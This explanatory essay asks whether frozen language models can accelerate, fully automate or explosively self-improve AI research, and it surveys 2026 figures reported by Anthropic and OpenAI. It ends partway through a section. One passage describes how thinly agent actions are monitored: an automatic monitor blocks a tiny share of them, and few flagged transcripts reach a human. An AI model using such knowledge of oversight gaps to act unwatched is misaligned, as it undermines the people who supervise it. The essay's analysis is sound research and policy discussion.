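# Can AI models that do not learn on the job accelerate AI research?

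## What is a frozen model, and what would it mean for one to drive AI research?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights. An AI company sets these weights during training, and they stay the same after the model is released. Claude or Gemini has the same weights in the evening as it had in the morning, whatever its users told it in between. A model whose weights do not change while it is in use is called a *frozen model*.

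AI companies now use frozen models to help build those models' successors. A frozen model's weights stay the same however many experiments it runs. People, by contrast, get better at research partly by doing it. After a year on a project, they know what has already failed and which results to distrust. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI company staff, academics and officials, lists the ability to pick up new facts and skills on the fly among the likely prerequisites for highly automated AI research. According to the report, current systems have no way to accumulate either over time.

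### How the weights come to be fixed

The weights begin as random numbers. In *pretraining*, the developer runs the network over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The network predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced it. *Understanding AI*, an online introduction to the subject, describes this as a big loop that changes the weights slightly on each pass. The model's knowledge is spread across the whole network, and no single weight holds a fact.

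A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so the developer changes the weights further in *post-training*. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the sort of answer they prefer more likely. In another, the model attempts many practice tasks, such as programming problems, that software can score. The developer then releases the model and stops adjusting its weights. As the AI news publication Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights.

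The main technical obstacle to continued training is *catastrophic forgetting*. Because knowledge is spread across the network, adjusting the weights to fit something new tends to overwrite what was there before. Researchers first saw this in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that larger language models forget worse than smaller ones. Developers can limit the loss by mixing old data in with the new. They can also leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, a technique known as low-rank adaptation, which works for small updates but not for large changes of skill. Transformer's claim that developers must repeat the earlier training with the new material included is therefore too strong, as the article's own list of workarounds shows. With both methods, though, the developer makes the change and releases the result as a new version, so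 the model does not learn it on the job.

Even if someone solved forgetting, developers would still have reasons to freeze their models. A model that updated itself on every user's feedback would be easy to corrupt on purpose. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also pointed out that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid if the model kept changing afterwards.

Frozen models lack *continual learning*, which is lasting improvement from experience after release, especially through changes to the weights. Prototypes exist. Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a larger core model, and the module changes its own weights whenever it receives surprising input. The core stays frozen, but the whole system is not a frozen model because the module changes during use. Google's later Nested Learning work lets some layers of a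 network update quickly while others hold steady. Its demonstration model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less".

### Frozen weights, changing skill

A frozen model's performance can still vary, because its output depends on both its weights and the text it is given, and freezing fixes only the weights. That text can include instructions, code or the results of yesterday's experiments. A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, the word fragments mentioned above. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels.

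*In-context learning* means doing better at a task because of material in the context, with the weights unchanged. OpenAI first demonstrated it in 2020 with GPT-3. Suppose a model is choosing settings for an experiment from the task description alone, and it picks a common setting that makes the experiment crash. If the same model is also given records showing that the last four attempts crashed at that setting, it will probably pick another, so its success rate may improve with the same weights.

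Some people would not call this learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights, and likens a model with stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead. Like him, the model benefits from its notes only while they are in front of it, and has to make sense of them afresh each time. A model with a long context window may also use its contents poorly. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) quotes one researcher who considered the capacity to process a longer context "orthogonal to your ability to actually use that context". Models have improved a great deal since then, but the distinction still holds. For research, it matters whether the next experiment goes better than the last one, and changing the weights is only one way to achieve that.

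### Where learning can happen

The quickest learning happens within a single session. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools. It might write some code, see an error message and try something else. The context records each attempt and its outcome, so later attempts can draw on earlier ones. When the session ends, this record is lost unless something outside the model has saved it.

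What a model learns in one session can carry over to the next if its *scaffold* saves it. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory files, a search procedure and helper agents. It can keep a *research log*, a stored record of experiments, results and decisions, and feed the relevant parts to the model in a later session. Simple versions are already in daily use. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic account of how new data scientists at the company give their entire codebase to its coding agent, Claude Code, which navigates the code partly by reading files named CLAUDE.md stored alongside it. Chatbots that seem to remember their users similarly look up saved information in a separate database.

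The slowest route runs between *model generations*, the successive models that a developer trains and releases in a series. The developer can train a new model partly on records of what the previous one did, which puts that experience into the new model's weights but leaves the old model's unchanged. A frozen model can also help create practice tasks for its successors. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for training future models by reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made by himself.

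A note in a log is available to the next session within minutes, but the model must find it, read it and interpret it correctly every time. Training can turn the same experience into something closer to a habit, but this requires waiting for the next model.

### What AI research consists of

Whether any of this is good enough depends on the work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks under six phases. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs by the tasks they involve. Its entries are too vague to be of much use for describing AI laboratories. For example, the first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

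Owen asked his interviewees about a sample task in which an AI system replaces an existing model's attention mechanism with *sparse attention*, then briefly trains the altered model further and evaluates it. A language model uses attention to relate each piece of text to the other pieces. Sparse attention saves computing power by relating each piece to only some of the others. The examples below extend this task into a whole project to illustrate all six phases, and the definitions follow the summary of Epoch AI's phases in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

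| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Judge whether sparse attention deserves a month of someone's time and the computing power to test it |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Choose which variants to try and what to compare them with |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the new attention code and fit it into the existing model |
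| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Start the training run, watch it, and rescue it if it goes wrong |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Work out whether a poor score means a bad idea or a bug |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Write a memo on the main takeaways for colleagues |

The phases of research take very different amounts of time. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. For the eight researchers interviewed, coding and debugging made up much of the work. Forming hypotheses and planning seemed to go quickly, though the interviewees considered them vital too. An AI system could do the tasks that fill most of a researcher's hours and still leave the researcher to make the decisions on which the project depends.

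They also differ in how clearly success is defined. Swapping one attention mechanism for another is a *bounded task*, meaning that somebody has fixed the goal in advance, and usually the test of success too. In *open-ended research*, the researcher must also decide what to try, what counts as evidence and when to stop. Another interviewee gave the example of an agent that has to work out how to raise a model's score on some measure from 75% to the 80% the team needs. Even there, the agent has a target. Deciding whether that score was the right thing to improve comes earlier and is harder to check.

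Analysis can be tricky in a way the table does not show. Suppose an agent tries a method from a published paper and reports that it failed. One interviewee asked whether you would then assume that the method does not work or that the agent made a mistake. A wrong answer affects what the team does next, and later sessions will repeat the error if the research log records the failure without noting the doubt.

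Epoch AI calls the taxonomy a first attempt and notes that future AI systems might make progress in ways unlike human research. For instance, they may not need memos if they can communicate with each other in other ways. So a frozen model would not have to work the way a human researcher does to do the same job.

### Three claims of rising strength

The statement that frozen models can "drive" AI research could mean at least three things.

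The weakest claim is *acceleration*, that frozen models make human-led research go faster. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The acceleration claim does not require the model to remember a project for months, since the people working with it can do that.

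*Full automation* is the claim that frozen models can do all of the work in every phase, including making the decisions. This goes further than OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which the company describes as working under human supervision. It is also well beyond what tests have shown. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents working independently achieved at most 15% of the gain from one training method that human researchers had devised. With full automation, no human would be left to supply the memory and judgment that the models lack, so these would have to come from the models' training, notes or successors.

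The strongest claim is that frozen models could set off a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better software drives accelerating AI progress on a roughly fixed stock of computer hardware. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than humans would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), on how AI is being used to build AI, describes a loop in which better AI systems get more research done, and the research leads to systems that are better still. AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full automation of this loop. It adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up, so the term doesn't imply an explosion.

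AI could accelerate research without fully automating it. Toner and colleagues sketch a future in which AI automates coding and experiments but cannot come up with new research programmes, so the remaining human work limits the overall pace. In another of their scenarios, progress is very rapid, but people keep finding that it requires new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Automation also does not guarantee an explosion. They describe a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research but each round of work yields too little to sustain further compounding, so capabilities level off. Epoch AI notes that, on some definitions, an explosion could start well before full automation, because AI would already be giving researchers a large boost.

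Frozen weights may therefore be a minor inconvenience for one claim and a serious obstacle for another. When people lead the research, the practical issue is how often they have to supply what the model has not retained. Full automation depends on whether notes and training can replace that help entirely. An explosion also depends on the time between model generations, because a frozen model's experience can affect the weights only when a developer trains the next model.

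## Why might AI research need agents that learn over months?

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument that frozen weights are a serious obstacle in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, which he published on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in June 2025. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Patel drew on more than a hundred hours he had spent trying to get language models to help with the podcast, on tasks such as cleaning up transcripts and finding good clips. He rated the models five out of ten at such tasks and kept paying people to do them.

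Patel's explanation is that his editors improve. They notice small things about what the audience likes, think about how to work better, and become very good over time. A model can improve within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs of a draft, the model began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try it once, then sending them away and writing instructions for the next student. He says no child will learn to play by reading the instructions, however good they get.

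AI researchers build up experience in much the same way. Someone six months into a project on sparse attention has watched many runs fail. They may know that one test score jumps around for no good reason, or that an early comparison was unfair because nobody had tuned the older model properly. When a run goes wrong, they look in the right place first. For such a researcher, Patel's argument would go like this:

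1. Doing AI research well depends partly on knowledge and judgment that people build up over months on a project.
2. Reading the project's records does not give a newcomer the same knowledge and judgment.
3. Training before release cannot supply them either, because they concern a project that did not exist when the training took place.
4. A frozen model has only its training and whatever it reads.
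5. Therefore a frozen model cannot do AI research as well as an experienced human, and an agent that could would have to keep learning after release.

The fourth premise is true by definition, so the dispute is about the first three. The conclusion is also weaker than it may look, because a large group can make up for the weaknesses of its members. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this point to Kantrowitz (2025) in July 2025, in *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*. He imagined 10 million Nobel-winning biologists who could not absorb any new information, and expected them to make many breakthroughs anyway. Frozen models have an advantage over these biologists because they can read about each other's results. But the example leaves open how far the biologists could build on their own discoveries, as a long research programme requires.

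### Intelligence and expertise

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning. In November 2025 he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. If so, practice on a thousand old research projects would help a model less with the next one than it would help a person. *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, a summary of the interview, reports that Sutskever pictures superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old with a huge capacity to learn, rather than a finished store of knowledge. But this is a view about what to build, and it doesn't show that frozen models can't do research.

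Yu Su, a professor at Ohio State University, distinguishes intelligence from expertise in *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise* (2026). He also runs NeoCognition, a company that works on agents and continual learning, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He defines intelligence as the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem from the available context, and expertise as the ability to act reliably, efficiently and with judgment in a particular domain. An expert who opens an enormous bug report goes straight to the most likely places, while a system with intelligence alone may have to launch a hundred attempts in parallel. Experts also know when a result is good enough to stop, which open-ended research requires.

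Su thinks that making models more intelligent without continual learning will produce the "world's smartest novice". Every company has its own tools, rules and habits, and he doubts that any single fixed model could hold them all. He makes an exception for coding, because the work, its history and its tests already exist as text that an agent can read. Some AI research, such as writing and running experiments, looks a lot like coding, but deciding whether to spend another month on an idea looks more like the local judgment that Su believes agents have to acquire on the job. His distinction is conceptual, and his talk gives no measurements of how much expertise AI research requires.

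### What a newcomer can pick up

Amodei thinks that coding agents have already solved much of the problem. He told Patel in early 2026 that Claude Code's lack of a year's experience at Anthropic is not one of the main complaints the company's engineers have about it. A new employee might need six months to understand a codebase, whereas the model reads the code into its context window and starts work.

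Patel answered that code is a special case because the codebase works as an external memory, which most jobs lack. That objection applies much less to AI research than to video editing, since research projects leave behind code, logs and results. But code often doesn't show why a team made its choices. Patel gives an example from his own programming, in which Claude Code summarised a long session, left out the reason for an optimisation that the two of them had worked hard to find, and then undid it. Better notes would have prevented that mistake, but somebody has to know in advance which reasons will matter.

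AI labs also constantly hire people who do useful work on projects that are new to them, so a researcher can contribute without months of experience on a project. But the project may still need some people who have that experience. New employees start learning on their first day, and they have colleagues who remember earlier work on the project. Even so, as Patel pointed out to Amodei, employers often say that a new hire wasn't much use for the first few months. A team of frozen models is more like a lab where everyone joined this morning, with excellent general training and a shelf of documents. The example of new staff is therefore stronger evidence that frozen models can accelerate human-led research than that they can fully automate it.

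Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave another reply in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, arguing that the inability to learn on the job was never the main thing holding the models back. At the time, agents working alone on software could not match a person who had three hours, and Greenblatt thought this was because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. More familiarity with the project would not have fixed that. His reply was reasonable in June 2025 but is weaker now, because OpenAI's research intern completes some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As agents stop failing at short tasks, whatever they lack on long projects should become easier to see.

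### Whether reading can replace practice

The saxophone example slightly understates what frozen models can do. Nobody can learn the physical skill of playing an instrument just by reading, but a good part of research consists of text. The students in the example are also beginners, while a frozen model is more like a professional musician who has never met the band and has to rely on someone else's notes about it. That musician won't play as well as a regular member, but will play far better than a beginner with written instructions.

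How much a model can gain from such notes depends partly on how much text it can take in at once. Amodei describes in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but somewhat weaker and shorter-term. He told Patel that a million tokens could be equivalent to days of human learning. In the earlier interview with Kantrowitz, he said that nothing in principle prevents a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. Patel objected that context windows had grown little for about two years and that people report worse performance when the windows get very full. Amodei blamed the worse performance on companies training models with short contexts and then selling them with long ones, and called the whole matter an engineering problem.

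Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, thinks the problem is more fundamental than length. He predicts that if a developer removed all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the model could not answer tricky new questions or develop the subject further. The concepts depend on one another, so a person has to become comfortable with matrices before eigenvectors make sense, and that process changes the person's brain. A frozen model processes every sentence with the same weights, however many notes it has written for itself.

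Byrnes also doubts that a model could learn to keep learning by imitating people who do. Suppose a developer trains a network similar to a language model on the moves of a program that is teaching itself a video game over a million steps. The program improves because it keeps changing its own weights. Once the imitator's weights are frozen, it would have to reproduce the effect of those changes without updating its weights. Byrnes expects it to copy the sort of play it has seen and then stop improving. A model trained on the writing of expert researchers might likewise sound like an expert without having the learning process that made them experts.

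The main reply is that a model can write an explanation, read it back and build on it, so it does not have to understand everything in one pass through its network. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that it can easily use. Byrnes answers that these explanations are just more textbook material for the model to read. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when he proposed it, so both positions are predictions.

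Byrnes's case is strongest for research that creates a new set of concepts over many years. He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small amount of real learning. Six months of research on sparse attention mostly involves concepts from mathematics and computer science that are already in the training data, plus many facts about one project. If AI research can still make plenty of progress with existing concepts, as it may, then his argument rules out less than it seems to, even if it is correct.

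### Training on the project itself

The premise about training fits AI companies least well. Patel wrote as a customer, who can teach a model only by giving it text. An AI company owns the weights and can train a model on records of its own projects whenever it thinks the result is worth the cost. A co-writer of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of rapid AI progress, described this in another comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. In that scenario, the company trains its model further on new data every week and eventually every day, including more and more data from real work. Each version is still a frozen model, but a newer one soon replaces it.

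Patel doubts that such training would resemble human learning, because his editors got better without anyone building practice exercises for each part of their job. Greenblatt replied that people also learn largely by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could work similarly. He sees the differences as matters of degree, in that models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example.

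Both of these weaknesses matter in research because a large training run may give the agent only one example, and if the agent misreads a poor result, further training will strengthen the wrong habit. An AI company can partly compensate by running thousands of copies of the agent and training the same weights on their combined experience. Greenblatt thinks tricks like this will probably allow full automation of AI research before AI can match the best humans at learning efficiently on the job.

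### The forecasts and the state of the technology

Forecasts differ on how soon anyone can build agents that keep learning. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job on the fly as easily as a person does. The *AI 2027* writer gave even odds for the end of 2028, arguing that automated research would itself speed up the work. Amodei told Kantrowitz that Anthropic perhaps had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way", as quoted in Transformer.

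With less than a month of 2026 left, that prediction looks wrong, at least if it means models that update their weights as they work. No leading AI company appears to have released a general-purpose model that does. In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still treated continual learning as yet to come and held that notes passed between sessions were not enough. Under Douglas's wording, the prediction might still hold, since a person could be satisfied with less than weight updates. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects better use of notes and long contexts to become a quite useful substitute over 2026 and 2027. Amodei's later forecast, made in early 2026, gave a "good chance" of a solution within a year or two, and that period has not ended.

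Forgetting now looks like less of an obstacle than it once did. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, reviews several studies in which larger networks forget less, particularly after extensive pretraining. This conflicts with the evidence mentioned earlier that bigger language models forget more. Lampinen's case is stronger because he also notes that companies train their models in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Old knowledge often survives inside a network that seems to have lost it, and retraining only the last layers can bring it back.

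But developers manage those stages carefully, smoothing the change from one kind of data to the next and limiting how far the weights can move. An agent that spent months on one project would produce a narrower and messier stream of experience. Researchers also lack a settled theory of when such training fails. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) try to develop one in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

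Methods that update weights work on some tasks. In one of Google's Nested Learning experiments, a model learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With in-context learning alone, it lost much of the first language when it learned the second. A version with layers that updated at three different speeds kept nearly all of it. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary further training and separate models for each configuration.

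The Bosch systems are small, specialised models that learn from sensor data about a problem somebody has already defined. A research agent would have to work out for itself what to learn from. Bing Liu told Transformer that human-level learning requires a system to collect training data from arbitrary new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve. He said nobody had yet demonstrated this. Google's tests of HOPE did not examine whether it could pick up new skills in real settings.

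Lampinen thinks the main thing AI still lacks is learning that accumulates. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the old ones. Language models can learn a new task from their context, but researchers have no general method for carrying that knowledge into later work. One promising method, context distillation, trains a model to give the same answers without notes in its context as it gave with them. Lampinen thinks a combination of notes, retrieval and distillation might be enough, or AI may need a design without such a sharp boundary between context and weights. He also cautions that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal. Language models have produced new mathematics even though a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than they do.

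Even a working method for continual learning would create new problems. It could make earlier safety tests unreliable and undermine alignment methods. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out that many of these methods assume a single model that stays the same. Running a model that kept changing could also be expensive. Patel (2026) estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when more than 2,400 streams of text share the same weights. A single user with personal weights might get less than a hundredth of that efficiency. This would be less of a problem for an AI company, because thousands of its research agents could share one set of updated weights.

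## What do AI labs report that frozen models already do?

AI companies already use frozen models for much of their research, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in 2026. Neither company has said that any of these models changes its weights while it works, so the figures give some idea of how much research is possible without continual learning, at least with people helping.

### Code written by Claude

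Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, or added to the shared codebase that everyone builds on. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. The 80% figure is the proportion of lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated the share at 90% or more, an estimate that includes scripts and experimental code.

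Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude writes at least 80% of that code, the remainder is at most 1.6 times what an engineer merged per day in 2024. Engineers probably don't type more code than they did then, and one employee had written none for about five months, so some of the remainder probably didn't come from people either. Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing has gaps and that the untraced lines include files that other software generated automatically.

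Neither figure measures research progress. Claude might write 300 lines where a person would have written 100, and code for an experiment that fails counts as much as code that improves the next model. Anthropic accepts eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It also says it doesn't reward employees for the number of lines they write, so they have little reason to inflate the count.

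More code also needs more checking. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they are final. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that developers still have to check AI-written code line by line because too much of it does not work. The same engineers probably could not read eight times as much code that carefully, and Anthropic says human review has become a new bottleneck.

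### How much staff think they gain

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have with no AI models. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic found the general picture plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

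The size of the reported gain depends on what "four times as much" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reads it strictly, so that AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for every hour that passes. That would include their meetings and thinking as well as their coding. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Some respondents may have meant something weaker, such as finishing a piece of code four times as fast.

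METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value in its own survey of people who use AI at work. It defined "speed" as the difference in how long tasks take, and "value" as what the respondent, their team or their managers would find valuable. Speed can exaggerate the benefit when people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before. Anthropic's report contains a possible example. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the fixes were useful but did not save the company four years of an engineer's time.

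People are also poor at estimating such gains. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and wording, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The poll of 130 people is less affected by the sample size problem, but its respondents were still guessing how they would have done without AI.

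### Success on difficult tasks

Anthropic's data on coding sessions come closer to measuring whether the work gets done. The company divides Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial to open-ended. In May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of the open-ended ones, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

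This standard is strict, since a session in which an engineer corrected Claude once and then got an excellent result does not count. It may still be lenient, because a fix can look fine at the end of a session and cause trouble a week later, and a judge from the same family of models may miss the same mistakes as the agent. The mix of tasks also changes over time, as engineers learn what Claude is good at and give it different work.

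Anthropic uses "open-ended" for problems without a clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Open-ended research demands more, because the researcher also has to choose the question. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect. Nobody had told Claude how to find the cause, but success was easy to recognise because the jobs would stop crashing.

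The example also suggests why frozen weights matter little for some research work. Claude could collect the evidence it needed from the running jobs within one session, so it did not need to remember anything from the previous month. Anthropic released several new models during the six months, so the improvement over that time did not require any model to learn on the job. The engineers, who do learn on the job, had probably also become better at using the models.

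### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By this measure, Claude "leads" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. The publication also gives figures on how Anthropic oversees its agents and divides up its computing power. It presents all of these as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors.

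The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part in the work, to level 5, where it works entirely on its own. Level 4, which appears to be what Anthropic means by "leads", covers work in which AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work that Anthropic measured, but had not reached level 5 on any of it.

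To produce the figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. Because the sample comes from written records, it may miss decisions that people made in conversation or in their heads. Claude is probably less involved in those decisions, so the true share could be lower than 26%.

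For most individual actions that Anthropic's agents take, the only check is another program. In August 2026 the agents took more than a billion actions, and an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of them. Other software flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, but sent only the 50 or so most urgent to a person. Engineers also see the results of their own agents' work.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may not continue at the same pace. A scale with a few broad levels can produce sudden jumps. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all up a level together. The remaining tasks are also likely to be harder, so the next 26% may take longer. Some people have nonetheless extrapolated from the rise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a projection by Benjamin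 Todd that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI measures how long its agents run and how much text they produce. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 hours for every hour people worked. A researcher working an eight-hour day would match that average by keeping four agents busy for a little over six hours. As recently as May, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000.

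These figures show how heavily OpenAI relies on agents, but an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. An agent might finish a day's programming in an hour, or spend the hour pursuing a bad idea. Several agents might attempt the same problem so that the researcher can keep the best answer. The averages also include managers and people who build infrastructure, because OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation.

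At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose along with use of Codex, the company's coding agent. In August 2026 it reached its highest level since the data began in January 2025. This number is a closer measure of research progress than running time is. But OpenAI notes that the computing power available to its researchers also grew significantly over the period, and more computing power lets a team run more experiments without any help from agents. The correlation with Codex use therefore doesn't show how many of the extra experiments agents made possible.

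OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This fits the idea that people make the plans, but the amount of text is a poor guide to importance. A decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines, so planning might be a small share of the output even if agents did all of it.

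Some of the best evidence of real change is less formal. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers are also posting less in a main internal technical support channel, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the traffic. Nobody was trying to score well on these measures, so they are harder to dismiss than a count of tokens. This kind of help also depends on local knowledge, which a frozen model has to look up each time. Agents are apparently good enough at looking up facts about OpenAI's systems that researchers rely less on colleagues who remember them.

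### The research intern and its supervisors

OpenAI bases its claim to have built an automated research intern on data like these. It defines such an intern as a system that can do well-defined tasks people assign, but doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive. Systems that differ widely in reliability and independence could therefore meet the definition.

Agents still need considerable help from people. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, excluding tasks with an uncertain outcome. It estimated each task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic's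 76% is not comparable, because Anthropic does not count a session as a success if the user had to correct the agent.

OpenAI does not break these interventions down by cause. In some, a researcher may be correcting an ordinary programming mistake, which a better frozen model could avoid. In others, the researcher may know something the agent could not have known, however intelligent it was, such as that the team already tried the same approach and it failed for reasons nobody wrote down. Better models would need less help of the first kind, but for the second, agents will keep needing people, better records or some way to learn on the job. A breakdown by cause would be better evidence of how much continual learning matters than any of the figures the companies have published.

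### Checks from outside

Both companies are reporting on their own progress and have an interest in how it looks. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and came days after the company filed to go public. A company in that position might want investors to see fast progress but regulators to see less of it, so its figures could be biased in either direction.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its research had sped up considerably because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less confident in that judgment than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to register further gains (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, which METR was allowed to read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible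 we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From one of the private indicators, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97, which is consistent with the public wording but higher than most readers would have assumed from it.

METR read the private report as part of a wider investigation. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that METR's staff studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. This makes it much less likely that the company's own figures reflect only more agent activity and more chips. But outsiders cannot check all of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that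 Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so as not to help its competitors.

### Which phases people have handed over

People have delegated the building phase more fully than any other. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and the engineers direct and review its work. Agents also do much of the work of running experiments, including watching training runs and repairing infrastructure. In both phases, an agent can usually find out within a session whether its work has succeeded.

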